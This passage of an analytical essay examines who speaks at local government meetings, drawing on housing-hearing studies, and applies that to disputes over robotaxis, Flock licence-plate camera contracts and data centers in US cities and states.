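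## Who speaks for scattered groups: public meetings and robotaxis

In a town without an activist like Brian Hofer, the council still hears from whoever comes to its meetings. If those people resemble the town's other residents, a few dozen speakers can represent the thousands who stayed at home. The best evidence on whether speakers resemble other residents comes from meetings about housing, because some towns record each speaker's name and address.

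### Who speaks about new homes

Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019), in *Who Participates in Local Government?*, studied the minutes of planning and zoning boards in 97 cities and towns around Boston. They collected public comments from 2015 to 2017 on proposals to build more than one home. They matched 2,580 of the 3,123 speakers to the state's list of registered voters.

Speakers were almost 59 on average, about eight years older than other voters. Women made up 43% of speakers but 51% of the list. Speakers had been registered at the same address about five and a half years longer than other voters, and had voted in half of all elections, compared with 27% for the rest. The list doesn't show who owns a home, so the researchers checked property records for one town, Arlington. Renters were 39% of its population but 22% of the 85 people who spoke there.

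Speakers' views also differed from their neighbours'. About 63% of comments opposed the project under discussion and fewer than 15% supported it. In a 2010 referendum, 56% of voters in these towns voted to keep a state law that lets developers of affordable housing bypass local zoning. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because somebody can reasonably support that law and object to a particular building. But the gap was large even in Cambridge, where 80% voted to keep the law and only 40% of comments favoured the project.

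Older people and men were more likely to speak, but they were no more likely than other speakers to oppose a project. Einstein and colleagues think the stakes explain the opposition better. Neighbours get the traffic and noise, while many of the people who would move in live in other towns and may never hear of the proposal. Massachusetts requires towns to mail notice of a hearing to the nearest property owners. The developer was often the only person who spoke in favour. Some opponents could also afford their own evidence. A man in Foxborough commissioned a traffic study, which typically costs thousands of dollars.

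### Easier meetings, similar speakers

When the pandemic moved these meetings online, residents could speak without travelling or finding a babysitter. If those obstacles had been keeping people away, the mix of speakers should have changed. *Still Muted* (Einstein, Glick and colleagues, 2021) examined online meetings in the same towns between March and September 2020. The share of homeowners was 25 percentage points higher among the 798 speakers than among voters. The gap was 22 points for people over 50 and 13 points for white people. Only 13% of speakers supported the project under discussion, almost the same share as before.

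The pandemic also left many renters and parents with less time, so the mix of speakers might have been better in a calmer year. But in a much larger study, *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, Martin and Venugopal (2026) also found little sign that remote access changes who speaks. They transcribed more than 25,000 council meetings held in 115 California cities between 2015 and 2024. Of the 96 cities that had let people speak live by phone or video, 61 later stopped. Fewer people spoke after that, with no clear change in who they were, though the paper is inconsistent about whether their ages changed.

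This study is more relevant to AI than the housing research, because councils also vote on cameras and gunshot detectors. About one registered voter in a thousand speaks at a council meeting in a given year, or 40 people in a town with 40,000 voters. The speakers were about four years older than other voters, more often male, and slightly more likely to own a home. About 62% were white, compared with 46% of other voters. Most had spoken at more than one meeting.

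Martin and Venugopal also found that many more people came when land use was on the agenda, so a data center would probably draw a bigger crowd than renewing a camera contract. Opponents of either should probably start early, because 87% of council votes were unanimous and only about 1% of proposals that reached a vote failed. The 1% excludes proposals that officials withdrew after seeing the reaction, so objectors may win more often than that.

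Remote access is still worth having because it saves its users an evening. But making attendance easier doesn't seem to be enough to bring in people who have little at stake or don't know about the meeting. Einstein and colleagues conclude that governments and advocacy groups would have to mobilise them. They add that it may be easier to organise people around policing than around housing, which would be encouraging for opponents of police cameras.

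### When politicians give neighbourhoods a veto

Foster and Warren (2025), in *Why participation?*, argue that abolishing hearings could make unequal outcomes worse, even though they attract such an unrepresentative group. They built a mathematical model of a city with two neighbourhoods, A and B. A developer wants to build something that benefits the whole city but harms whichever neighbourhood gets it. The politician in charge cares more about B and doesn't know how much harm either would suffer.

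The politician has three options:

- **Decide alone.** The project goes to A, because the politician has no information that would justify putting it in B.
- **Hold hearings.** Residents can delay the project, but this takes effort, so the amount of delay they cause reveals how much harm they expect. The delay is also costly for the politician.
- **Give each neighbourhood a veto.** Each names the compensation it wants, and the developer builds where the price is lower.

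Let w be the weight the politician gives to harm in A relative to harm in B, so that w = 1 means equal concern. After a hearing, the project goes to A whenever

harm to B ≥ w × harm to A.

Suppose w is 0.5, and the harm to each neighbourhood is equally likely to be anything from zero to the same maximum. Then A gets the project 75% of the time, avoiding it only when A would suffer more than twice as much as B. With vetoes, A would get it 50% of the time, only when it would suffer less than B. If the politician decided alone, A would get it every time. Hearings are therefore unfair to A in this example, but better for A than having no say.

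The politician's bias also determines their choice. A very biased politician decides alone, because almost nothing residents could reveal would change the decision. A nearly impartial one grants vetoes, which avoid the delays of hearings and put the project where it does less harm. Politicians in between hold hearings, as long as the delays aren't too damaging. Hearings would then be common in unequal cities even if they didn't cause the inequality.

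The model assumes that the project will go ahead somewhere, so it can't describe a technology that every neighbourhood might refuse. It also assumes that vetoes cause no delays or bargaining costs, which makes them look better than they are. The model fits a data center that must go in one district or another much better than a fleet of robotaxis that drives through all of them.

### From housing to robotaxis

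None of this research is about AI, so applying it to robotaxis is an inference. A robotaxi service has no neighbouring property owners who get a letter about the hearing. The people with the most to lose are drivers, who may live anywhere in the region and rent their homes. Many belong to organisations that can send a representative to a weekday meeting.

If the stakes matter more than age or home ownership, though, robotaxi disputes should still resemble housing disputes. Drivers would take the place of the neighbours and the robotaxi company that of the developer, and would-be passengers would be as absent as future tenants.

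### New York's offer to its towns

In January 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting robotaxi companies run limited commercial pilots outside New York City. Municipalities could opt in, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles would set the terms and run the programme. Companies the state selected would pay a $1 million fee, according to Streetsblog's *Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs* (2026). They would also have to show local support, as Route Fifty's *Across New York, debate about the inevitability of driverless cars begins* reported.

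The fee would have favoured companies that planned to operate in many places, if one payment covered them all. The firm in the invented example gained $400,000 from each town of 60,000 people, so it would have needed three towns to recover the fee.

Hochul withdrew the proposal on 19 February, before any town could choose. A spokesperson said that conversations with stakeholders, including legislators, had shown that "the support was not there". The timing surprised people on both sides, because the legislature hadn't yet published its own budget plans. Karines Reyes, an assembly member who sponsors a bill to ban robotaxis, said that she and her colleagues hadn't met to discuss the proposal. Route Fifty cites a New York Times report that Hochul was seeking labour's support for changes to car insurance, a higher priority.

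The table shows where some of the main groups stood, based on Streetsblog, Route Fifty and a report by the journalist Kachwala.

| Group | Position | Whom it represents | Other interests or ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Taxi Workers Alliance | Against robotaxis | Yellow cab and ride-hailing drivers | Fought for debt relief for taxi owners and protections for app drivers |
| Transport Workers Union | Against robotaxis | Transit workers | Has resisted automation on the subway for decades |
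| Independent Drivers Guild | Wants a statewide ban | App drivers | Uber supports it |
| Open Plans | Sceptical | People who want streets with fewer cars | Wants more safety data and privacy protection |
| Disability advocates | Questioned the withdrawal | Disabled passengers | The American Council of the Blind works with Waymo |
| CenterState CEO | Questioned the withdrawal | Upstate businesses | Wants robotaxis to fill gaps in public transport |
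| Mothers Against Drunk Driving | Promotes Waymo's cars | Victims of drunk driving | Has received money from Waymo |
| Chamber of Progress | Criticised the withdrawal | Technology companies | Google and Uber both fund it |

The opponents included groups whose members work mostly in New York City, which the proposal excluded. They may have feared that pilots elsewhere would make it harder to keep robotaxis out of the city later. But any council in Rochester or Buffalo that wanted robotaxis lost the chance to approve them, and residents there who opposed them never had to attend a hearing.

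Drivers had good reason to organise early. App-based rides overtook yellow cabs in about five years, and many drivers blamed the city for acting too slowly while they fell into debt. That experience makes the Taxi Workers Alliance a repeat player, and its leader, Bhairavi Desai, said its members had "battle scars to remind us of lessons". They had also gained an ally in Zohran Mamdani, who joined a hunger strike for taxi drivers' debt relief in 2021 and whose mayoral administration let Waymo's test permit lapse.

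### Uber as an opponent

Uber asked New York to slow down on robotaxis, saying that they lacked political support and that the state should first discuss worker protections, disabled access and congestion. A company official denied that competition from Waymo was a reason. But Uber works with robotaxi developers elsewhere, including on a service that Volkswagen planned to launch in Los Angeles in 2026, so it evidently doesn't object to replacing drivers in general.

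Uber had also spent more than $3 million on advertisements for Hochul's insurance proposal, which would make it harder for crash victims to get full compensation. Its chief executive had donated to Hochul's campaign. Uber stood to gain from both the withdrawal and the insurance changes if the governor gave up robotaxis to win support for those changes, though this doesn't show that Uber asked for the withdrawal.

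Some published figures for Waymo's own lobbying cover different officials. Route Fifty gives at least $2.5 million since 2019 for city and state officials combined, while The Next Web's *New York City has defeated Waymo* gives at least $1.8 million for state officials only. That would leave about $700,000 for lobbying the city, though neither article breaks down its total and they may not cover exactly the same months.

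Even the larger figure is only about $350,000 a year, less than an eighth of what Uber spent on the insurance advertisements. Waymo had just raised $16 billion and could have spent far more if it had thought money was the main obstacle. Its lobbying preceded a test permit and a governor's proposal, so it may have achieved something, but neither lasted once organised drivers and their allies objected.

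### Who wants local control, and when

New York's unions were sceptical of a plan to let towns decide, but in California the Teamsters wanted cities to have more power. The union praised San Francisco's government for supporting SB 915, a state bill that would have given large cities some control over robotaxis (Teamsters, 2024).

The two positions are consistent because New York didn't allow commercial robotaxis and California did. Local control would have let robotaxis into some New York towns and restricted them in some Californian cities. Waymo had the opposite interest in New York and said it was disappointed to lose the opt-in. Both sides apparently judge local approval by whether it would allow more or fewer robotaxis than the existing state rules.

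Unions have usually prevailed in state legislatures this year. Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026) reported in May that bills to expand driverless vehicle use had stalled in at least eight states. Groups tied to the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, had campaigned against the bills, citing jobs, safety and local control. Ride-hailing firms often did better with state governments than with city governments, but Waymo has met organised opponents at both levels.

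### Minneapolis, Boston and San Diego

In autumn 2026, the Minneapolis city council passed an ordinance that would have required a human safety monitor inside every robotaxi. Supporters said it would protect thousands of rideshare jobs. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it and called it a back-door ban. That description seems fair, since a company that has to pay someone to sit in each car loses much of the reason for automating it.

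On 15 October the council failed to override the veto, getting seven of the nine votes it needed, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). In 2024 the council had overridden a veto and raised drivers' pay, so organised drivers don't always win even where they have won before. Waymo was still only testing in the city, with people behind the wheel, and the ordinance's supporters promised to try again. In the same week St. Paul's council took a slower approach and asked its planning commission to study possible rules on safety, data and workers.

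Boston councillors proposed stricter terms in October 2025. Their ordinance would have kept robotaxis out until the city had studied the effect on drivers' jobs and set permit requirements. Bloomberg Law's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025) reported that even then each car would need a human operator who could intervene. The study could have given drivers better evidence at the city's expense. But if every car must have an operator whatever the study finds, the study can affect only when robotaxis arrive, not how they operate.

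San Diego's objectors won every local vote but could not stop the robotaxis. In November 2025, two weeks after Waymo announced that it was coming, the transit agency's Taxi Advisory Committee voted to oppose it, according to the Times of San Diego (2025). KPBS's *MTS board opposes expansion of Waymo in San Diego* (2026) reported that the agency's full board did the same in January, almost unanimously. The board asked the state to restore communities' right to vote on whether robotaxis may operate, and planned formal protests to the two state agencies that issue the permits, according to the Times of San Diego (2026).

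In September 2026 the city council considered a resolution that made a similar request to the state and supported protecting workers. KOGO News' *SD Rollout Of Autonomous Cars To Slow Down?* (2026) reported that transport workers and labour leaders planned to join two council members at a news conference an hour before the meeting. The resolution passed unanimously, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026), but it could only ask the state to act. One of the two council members, Sean Elo-Rivera, also chaired the taxi committee and had proposed the transit board's resolution. San Diego's drivers therefore had an experienced ally at all three stages, while would-be passengers had no committee of their own.

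### What a city can do when the state decides

Texas and Florida prohibit cities from regulating robotaxis, and California gives them almost as little power. *Laws and Regulations Governing the Use of Autonomous Vehicles* (Rubio-Cornejo, 2025), a memo from the head of Los Angeles' transport department to the city council, describes California's system. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles licenses the testing and deployment of the cars, and its Public Utilities Commission licenses the passenger service. Cities can't issue permits or set operating requirements. SB 915 would have changed that for cities with more than 250,000 people, but its author withdrew it.

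By September 2025 Waymo had more than 500 cars serving about 120 square miles of the Los Angeles area. The city wanted trip data to see, for example, which neighbourhoods the cars served and whether they obeyed speed limits. It uses a data system to supervise taxis but can't require robotaxi companies to join. The city can tell Waymo about road closures and ask it to avoid them, but couldn't confirm that the company always did.

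Airports are an exception because they can set their own terms for commercial vehicles, so San Diego's transit board tried to keep driverless cars from serving the city's airport. Passengers who want to take a robotaxi there might notice such a restriction more than any resolution.

Another approach is to give cities money and information but no veto. A resolution before the Los Angeles City Council (2026) supported SB 1246, a state bill that would impose penalties of up to $10,000, payable to the local government, for each vehicle that obstructs an emergency operation. Companies would also have to publish monthly reports on stoppages and their response times. Under such a law, a city could collect penalties even if nobody had come to a hearing, though it would still have to find and prove the obstruction.

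### For whom the groups spoke

It is hard for one group to speak for everyone it claims to represent, as the differing needs of disabled passengers show. The American Council of the Blind works with Waymo, whose cars, unlike some human drivers, don't refuse passengers with service animals. But someone who uses a wheelchair may need a different vehicle, and another passenger may need a driver's help to get in.

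The San Diego Accessibility Advisory Board's *Ensuring Equitable and Accessible Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles in San Diego* (2026) puts these passengers first. The board asks the city to require that at least 10% of the fleet be wheelchair-accessible at any hour, with waits no longer than for other cars. It also wants a telephone line for disability complaints and regular audits, and it worries that older people who aren't comfortable with smartphones could be left stranded. It does not ask for a ban. Its proposals would probably help wheelchair users more than a human monitor who has no duty to assist them, but San Diego lacks the power to impose them.

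Drivers had more people speaking for them, though some could still lose out. One New York bill would require robotaxis to have taxi licences, and some have suggested that companies could lease existing medallions from their owners. Medallion owners would then earn income from the cars that replaced them. App drivers don't own medallions, and some fear such a deal would leave them with nothing.

The Independent Drivers Guild speaks for app drivers, but its ties to Uber could become a problem. Uber and its drivers both now gain from keeping Waymo out. If Uber brought robotaxis to New York, the drivers would need a group willing to oppose the company, and those outside a union might not have one. Riders similarly relied on Uber to speak for them during the ride-hailing disputes.

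Street safety groups speak for many pedestrians, and some of these groups were sceptical of the New York proposal, but pedestrians could also benefit from robotaxis. Waymo told Route Fifty that its fleet of about 3,000 cars was preventing roughly one serious-injury crash every eight days. At that rate, a pilot with 100 cars would prevent one or two a year. The estimate comes from the company, and cars trained mostly in warmer places might do worse in an upstate winter. The Next Web also reported that Waymo recalled its software after its cars drove into highway construction zones 13 times. Still, if the estimate is roughly right, withdrawing the proposal will lead to a few avoidable injuries upstate.

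Mothers Against Drunk Driving could speak for the people who would be hurt in crashes, and it supports the technology, but its funding from Waymo makes that support easier to dismiss. The funding doesn't make the group wrong, and unions also have a financial interest in the outcome. But a council can't learn from either how residents without such an interest would weigh a safer street against a neighbour's lost job.

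Waymo spoke for would-be passengers, and said it had heard from thousands of New Yorkers who had used its cars in other cities. But it couldn't rally local customers as Uber had in Miami-Dade. A company that must wait for a town's permission has few customers there, so opt-in also makes it harder for supporters to organise.

That makes it hard to tell whether the unions in New York defeated a service that most upstate residents wanted or one they would have refused anyway. If the proposal had survived, councils with and without strong drivers' groups would have had to decide on the service. Comparing their decisions would have shown how much the groups mattered, though the councils would probably still have heard more from drivers than from people who wanted a ride.

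## When residents without money win: camera contracts and data centers

The drivers who opposed robotaxis in New York had unions to speak for them. Most people who drive past a licence plate reader have no such group, and each loses so little that, by Olson's argument, they will leave it to others to object. Yet local governments began dropping the cameras in large numbers in 2026. By 22 October, the Institute for Justice (2026), the law firm that helped Ken Leininger challenge Little Rock's taxi rules, had listed 284 local governments that had cancelled or declined to renew a camera contract since the start of 2025.

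In fights over data centers, the losses fall mainly on neighbours. Comparing these fights with disputes over camera contracts gives some idea of whether concentrated harm or money matters more in deciding who wins.

### What a town shares when it buys a camera

Aleksey explains in *Flock is out* (2026) that a plate reader stores the place, date and time along with each plate number. Flock's software also lets an officer search thousands of jurisdictions at once by typing in a description, such as a car's colour or a bumper sticker. Fortune (2026) reported that any police department with a contract could, in theory, reconstruct where a person drove, when and how often.

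Flock says its customers own the data and the system typically deletes it after 30 days. But the Los Angeles police department's inspector general found at least one contract that let the company keep data for five years and use it for "any purpose in Flock's sole discretion". Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, has since said the company will cut the default retention period to seven days, according to TechSpot (2026).

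A town that buys cameras for its own police may end up supplying data to many other departments. In Pflugerville, Texas, resident Sam Aly filed a records request and discovered that hundreds of outside agencies had been searching the city's data. Petrovich's *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface* (2026) reports the total in its title. The city manager had staff cover the lenses, and on 25 August the council voted unanimously to end the contract.

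Immigration enforcement made this sharing much more controversial. Flock denies having contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), but an officer elsewhere with access to a city's data can search it on ICE's behalf. After reports of such searches, the Santa Cruz, California, city council voted 6 to 1 in January 2026 to end its contract, according to Santa Cruz Local (2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, calls these arrangements "side-door handshakes", citing immigration-related searches on devices owned by public schools. Flock denies that the arrangements exist, according to Fortune (2026).

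A search of the camera records is a small loss of privacy for most drivers, but in some families it could lead to a parent's deportation. A small part of the diffuse group therefore had a great deal at stake, and immigrant organisations already existed to represent it. In Albany, California, Councilman Robin López asked his colleagues which of them had relatives whose movements the authorities had tracked because of their legal status.

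Conservatives had reasons to object too, so an objector could hope to find an ally on almost any council. Catherine Crump, a law professor quoted by TechSpot, cited reports that federal agents had used the cameras to identify people at a gun show and that a Texas sheriff's office had used them to search for a woman who had had an abortion. Gioino reported in *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate* (2026) that two Arizona cities, one leaning left and the other right, ended their contracts on the same day in August.

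### Similar hearings, different votes

Councils still reached different decisions on much the same complaints. These are some of the votes from 2026.

| City | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia, Missouri | 5 to 2 against renewal | The council began looking for alternatives to Flock |
| Albany, California | 4 to 0, with one abstention, against a replacement | Flock's contract expired three days later |
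| Fort Wayne, Indiana | 8 to 0 to stop using the readers | The city gave up Flock |
| San Diego, California | 7 to 0 to end the programme | Police lost access the next day |
| Oklahoma City, Oklahoma | 5 to 3 to renew | 90 cameras stayed, with new limits |
| Carrollton, Texas | Renewed | 82 cameras stayed |
| Jefferson City, Missouri | Renewed with one dissent | 21 cameras stayed |

Columbia's dispute took very little money to start. On 20 July two University of Missouri students took their concerns about Flock cameras to the council (Kaminski, *Growing concerns over Flock cameras in Columbia mirror national debate*, 2026). Councilwoman Christina Hartman later suggested a public hearing, and in September the council agreed to hold one (Alarcon, *Columbia City Council to hold public hearing on Flock cameras*, 2026). The contract ran until March 2027, so opponents had time to organise. The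 vote against renewal that Matos reported came sixteen weeks after the students spoke.

But a week later the council approved a motion to identify alternatives, according to the Columbia Missourian's *City Council approves motion to identify alternatives to Flock cameras* (2026). If Columbia buys similar cameras from another company, its residents will have changed the vendor without ending the surveillance. Santa Cruz also left open the possibility of a replacement. Other vendors have noticed the opportunity, as Diaz reported in *Flock Safety alternatives* (2026).

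Albany's residents won more when the council rejected a contract with Motorola that would have replaced Flock's 34 cameras with 24. The city had looked for vendors with public dashboards and a record of transparency, and received six proposals. Councilman John Miki wanted the police to have good tools and said residents trusted the department. He voted no because residents didn't trust the companies or other people who might get the data, a distrust that better contract terms could do little to reduce.

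Nearly 30 people addressed the Oklahoma City council and none supported the cameras, but the council renewed the $270,000 contract, as Frank reported in *Oklahoma City renews Flock surveillance camera contract despite privacy concerns* (2026). Only one of the five members who voted yes spoke in favor of it, and the mayor didn't explain his vote, according to Smothers's *City Council votes to renew contract for controversial Flock cameras* (2026). The opponents got some of what they wanted. The police plan to keep most data for seven days instead of 30 and to leave Flock's national database, and officers must give a reason for each search. The agreement lasts one year, so the council will have to decide again in 2027.

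Carrollton's council renewed its Flock camera contract despite complaints about surveillance, transparency and cost, according to Rivas Valenzuela's *'It's the best tool we have.' Carrollton renews Flock camera contract* (2026). The title of Oprea's *Cleveland City Council Warily Approves Flock Safety Renewal* (2026) suggests that Cleveland's council renewed reluctantly. San Jose kept its cameras in March but scaled back parts of the programme, according to KTVU's *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions* (2026). In Jefferson City, though it is in the same state as Columbia, only one council member opposed renewal in August, according to Kaminski's *Jefferson City Council renews Flock agreement amid nationwide debate over its use* (2026).

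Turnout alone doesn't seem to explain these results. The Institute for Justice's list includes Davidson County, North Carolina, where commissioners ended the contract after 14 people spoke against it. Oklahoma City's opponents brought about twice as many speakers and lost. Fort Wayne's council voted after weeks of study and public comment, according to Green's *Fort Wayne City Council rejects Flock camera contract* (2026). Those weeks may have given members time to change their minds as well as residents time to speak.

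### San Diego changes its mind

More than 100 people spoke at a San Diego council meeting in December 2025, but the council still let the police keep 54 surveillance technologies, including Flock license plate readers, according to Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025). The plate reader policy passed 5 to 3 (Times of San Diego, 2025). In June 2026, a council majority voted again to continue the contract.

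Stephen Whitburn, a council member who had repeatedly supported the cameras, changed sides on 13 October. He said people feared the cameras' use in immigration enforcement. His switch gave opponents a majority, as McWhinney reported in *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority* (2026). On 12 November news broke that the police had allegedly used the cameras to track one of their officers and a civilian with whom he was allegedly involved. Raul Campillo, another supporter, then called for the programme's suspension, giving opponents six of the nine votes, enough to override a veto.

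In October, Mayor Todd Gloria said that limiting the cameras would make life easier for criminals. He later promised not to veto a decision to end the programme, and on 16 November the council voted 7 to 0 to end it, with two members absent. The broadcaster KPBS reported these events in an article that PANA reposted as *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026). PANA, which works with immigrants and refugees, belongs to TRUST SD, the coalition that opposed the cameras.

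Since December, the coalition had gained more persuasive evidence but not much more money, and two council members who had supported the police now had a reason to change their votes. The coalition also had advantages that two students in Missouri lacked. TRUST SD had helped shut down an earlier network of streetlight cameras in 2020, and one of its members, Lilly Irani, has a doctorate in information and computer science. The local ACLU foundation had sued the city in September. And San Diego's surveillance ordinance requires a yearly review, so opponents knew the council would consider the cameras again.

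San Diego appears to be the largest American city to have shut off its own mounted camera network. Ubicquia, which supplied the camera hardware, will remove all 500 cameras for free, according to a San Diego Union-Tribune report reposted as PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026). This spares taxpayers one of the costs of reversing a deployment. Evidence that the police had already saved will remain.

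### How rare a refusal is

On 6 August the city council of Binghamton, New York, urged the mayor to end the city's Flock contracts. Its majority leader, Rebecca Rathmell, said over 80 municipalities in 28 states had ended theirs in the past five years, according to Pipe Dream (2026), a student newspaper. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, puts the number at 82, including 39 in the first five months of 2026. Flock has contracts with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies, Michigan Public reported, so fewer than 2% had left.

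Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, then counted 90 departures in August, more than in the five years before that summer.

| Who counted | Period | Governments that left | Share of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure reported by Common Dreams | 2021 to May 2026 | 82 | 1.6% |
| Secure Justice, reported by TechSpot | 2021 to August 2026 | 214 | 4.3% |
| Institute for Justice | January 2025 to 22 October 2026 | 284 | 5.7% |

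The percentages are rough. The 5,000 is a round number for agencies that have contracts, so it may leave out some that ended them, and a few of the 284 had only begun a free trial or had cancelled before anyone installed a camera. Still, a reasonable estimate is that about one customer in eighteen left in under two years.

Opponents of the cameras compile both of the larger counts. One comes from Secure Justice, run by Brian Hofer, who wrote surveillance ordinances as a volunteer in Oakland. The other comes from the Institute for Justice, which is suing San Jose and Norfolk, Virginia, over their cameras. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* relies on a community-maintained spreadsheet, includes suspensions and gives only approximate dates. The Institute for Justice's count excludes pauses and vendor changes but lists Newport, Kentucky, twice. These problems are too small to change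 the general picture.

Flock replies that it is still growing. Its spokesperson, Courtney Terlecki, said new city partnerships in 2026 had outnumbered nonrenewals by about ten to one. The company didn't say how many new customers it had, and "nonrenewals" may leave out contracts that cities ended early, which could be a large omission. Of the 30 entries at the top of the Institute for Justice's list, all from October 2026, 21 are early terminations.

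Only some of those 30 entries could be cases of residents persuading a council. An elected council or board voted in 14, a sheriff or police chief decided in eight, and a mayor decided in two. It is unclear who decided in the other six. Eleven entries mention pressure or concern from residents. In other cases officials seem to have cared more about money. Rowan County, North Carolina, thought it had better uses for the funds, and Itasca County, Minnesota, had called its cameras "easy money to cut" a month earlier.

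None of these counts includes the renewals that nobody opposed. Suppose that 2,500 agencies each decide on a contract in a given year, and residents contest 400 of those decisions and win 200. Residents would win half of their contests, but the vendor would keep 92% of the contracts. News reports would mostly cover the 400, so a reader could easily conclude that residents usually contest these contracts, when in this invented example they contest 16% of them.

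### What made objecting cheaper

Opponents in one town can now use work done elsewhere. DeFlock, an open-source project, maps the locations of plate readers, so a resident can find the nearest camera without filing a records request. The menu on DeFlock The USA's *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026) links to a camera map, a list of upcoming meetings, a document repository, guides to taking action and a list of local chapters. Newcomers still have to attend the meetings, but these resources can help them find out when to go and what to ask.

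Sharing of this kind let residents match the firm's cost per town in the earlier invented example. Rathmell's figure of more than 80 municipalities is a small instance. Somebody else had done the counting, and Rathmell could use the number to assure colleagues in Binghamton that they wouldn't be the first. Local groups also teach each other. DeFlock DC filled a room at a Washington library with residents for a session, and Harrisonburg, Virginia, ended its contract after members of DeFlock Harrisonburg spoke to the council.

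Records from one place can also persuade officials in another, since many agencies use Flock and its network. Springfield, Oregon, cancelled its contract after revelations in neighbouring Eugene. In Wisconsin, Winnebago County, the city of Fond du Lac and three smaller places announced together that they would leave Flock after learning that their data had gone out of state. The police chief in Menasha, also in Wisconsin, lost trust in the company because of how it had dealt with other municipalities.

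Departures also make the product less valuable to the customers who stay. The mayor of Richmond, Virginia, said the city wouldn't renew its contract because the cameras were "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using them. A data center, by contrast, works just as well if the next county refuses one. Camera opponents who fail in their own town may therefore benefit later from a vote somewhere else.

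Some of the help came from states. On 28 August the governor of Texas barred state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras, and three days later Florida's transport department banned plate readers on state highways. Both states have Republican governors. The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026) reports that several Florida sheriffs and some Texas localities then ended their contracts. State officials made local wins easier here, whereas residents who won locally in the ridesharing disputes often lost at the state level. Some of the 284 endings are probably better described as state decisions.

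Rather than wait for a vote, residents in 36 states have vandalised or destroyed plate readers, according to Fortune. The sheriff of St. Louis County, Minnesota, decided not to renew the camera contract after thieves took half the county's cameras, and King William County, Virginia, cancelled its contract after vandalism. Theft and vandalism shift costs onto the company and taxpayers, but they are crimes, and they give neighbours who want the cameras no chance to respond.

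### Cameras that no council approves

Residents had persuaded Binghamton's council, but the council acknowledged in its resolution that only the mayor, Jared Kraham, could end the contracts. Kraham credited the cameras with helping in hundreds of investigations and said that the police don't share data with ICE.

Officials can also avoid a vote by treating a purchase as exempt. San Diego's police signed a contract for another Flock product, a platform called Nova, in December 2025, the month of the long public hearing on plate readers. They said it didn't need to go through the city's surveillance review, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The public learned of the deal the following April.

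Small purchases are easy to miss because many cities let a manager or department head sign contracts below a certain value without asking the council. Oklahoma City pays about $3,000 a year for each camera. At that price, an official authorized to spend $50,000 could order a year of service for 16 cameras without a council vote.

Money from outside the city can have the same effect. A Texas Tribune investigation, described in The Record, found that a state agency had secretly used $30 million from a tax on car insurance to pay for Flock cameras. Free trials cost a town nothing at first, so a council may have no spending to approve. In Oceana County, Michigan, the sheriff cancelled a 90-day trial after a week because of public concern.

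Private customers don't need a council's approval to buy cameras. Homeowners' associations were Flock's first buyers, before police contracts came to dominate the business, according to Fortune (2026). A resident who objects to an association's camera has to persuade its board, and a driver from another neighbourhood has no vote in the association. Even when residents persuade a city to cancel its contract, cameras can remain on its streets. Asheville, North Carolina, cancelled its contract, but other municipalities still have cameras inside Asheville's limits.

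The lack of a formal vote doesn't always hurt objectors. A sheriff who can sign a contract alone can also end it alone, without a hearing or a majority. Sheriffs are usually elected, and several on the Institute for Justice's list cited residents' concerns as their reason for ending contracts. Persuading one official may take fewer evenings than persuading four council members, but if that official refuses, there is nobody else to ask until the next election.

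### Neighbours against data centers

A data center gives nearby residents more reasons to fight it. *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics* (Tran, 2026) describes people in Newton County, Georgia, whose wells ran dry or became contaminated shortly after construction began on a $750 million Meta data center. Gas turbines on or near a site can also pollute the air.

The same data center can also raise electricity bills for people who live far from it. The independent watchdog for PJM, which runs the electricity grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, attributed $9.3 billion of one year's price increases to demand from data centers, though some analysts blame the grid operator's forecasts and market rules for part of the increase. Tran calculates that the $9.3 billion comes to $300 to $400 per household. Even a fraction of that is far more than the $10 each resident lost in the earlier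 invented example, but the households are spread over many states, and most can't vote in the town that approves the data center. Neighbours who object to the noise may also be protecting these households, without any help from them.

Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, found that resistance blocked or delayed 20 projects worth $98 billion in 11 states between April and June 2025. That was two-thirds of the projects it was following that quarter. By April 2026, local moratoriums on construction had spread to at least 14 states.

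These figures call for some caution. A group that looks for local opposition will probably find the projects that provoke it, and may never list a data center that a county approved without complaint. The count combines blocked projects with delayed ones. A six-month delay could cost a developer a lot and persuade it to offer better terms, but the neighbours may still end up living beside the data center. The $98 billion is the total value of the projects, not the spending that opponents prevented.

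Secrecy can remove the neighbours' advantage, because even people with thousands of dollars at stake can't organise against a project they don't know about. Many technology companies ask local officials and utilities to sign nondisclosure agreements, which can hide a project's water use, electricity demand and location until the deal is nearly complete. In Hermantown, Minnesota, city, county and utility officials discussed a Microsoft data center for more than a year without telling the public, and residents found out from records.

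When officials approve a project anyway, residents can vote them out at the next election. In 2024, after the council of Warrenton, Virginia, approved an Amazon data center, voters removed the entire council. Residents of Chandler and Tucson, Arizona, have opposed projects more directly, by pursuing referendums and lobbying to have the projects overturned. An election costs residents little beyond the campaign, but replacing a council doesn't automatically cancel a permit the old council granted.

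**A refusal that didn't last**

Officials in Saline Township, Michigan, let developers build a data center to settle a lawsuit over an earlier refusal. The township has only about 3,000 people, so if defending the refusal in court had cost $300,000, an invented but plausible sum, each resident's share would have been $100. In San Diego, with about 1.4 million people, it would have been a little over 20 cents. A small township can therefore have a good reason to settle even if its lawyers think it might win.

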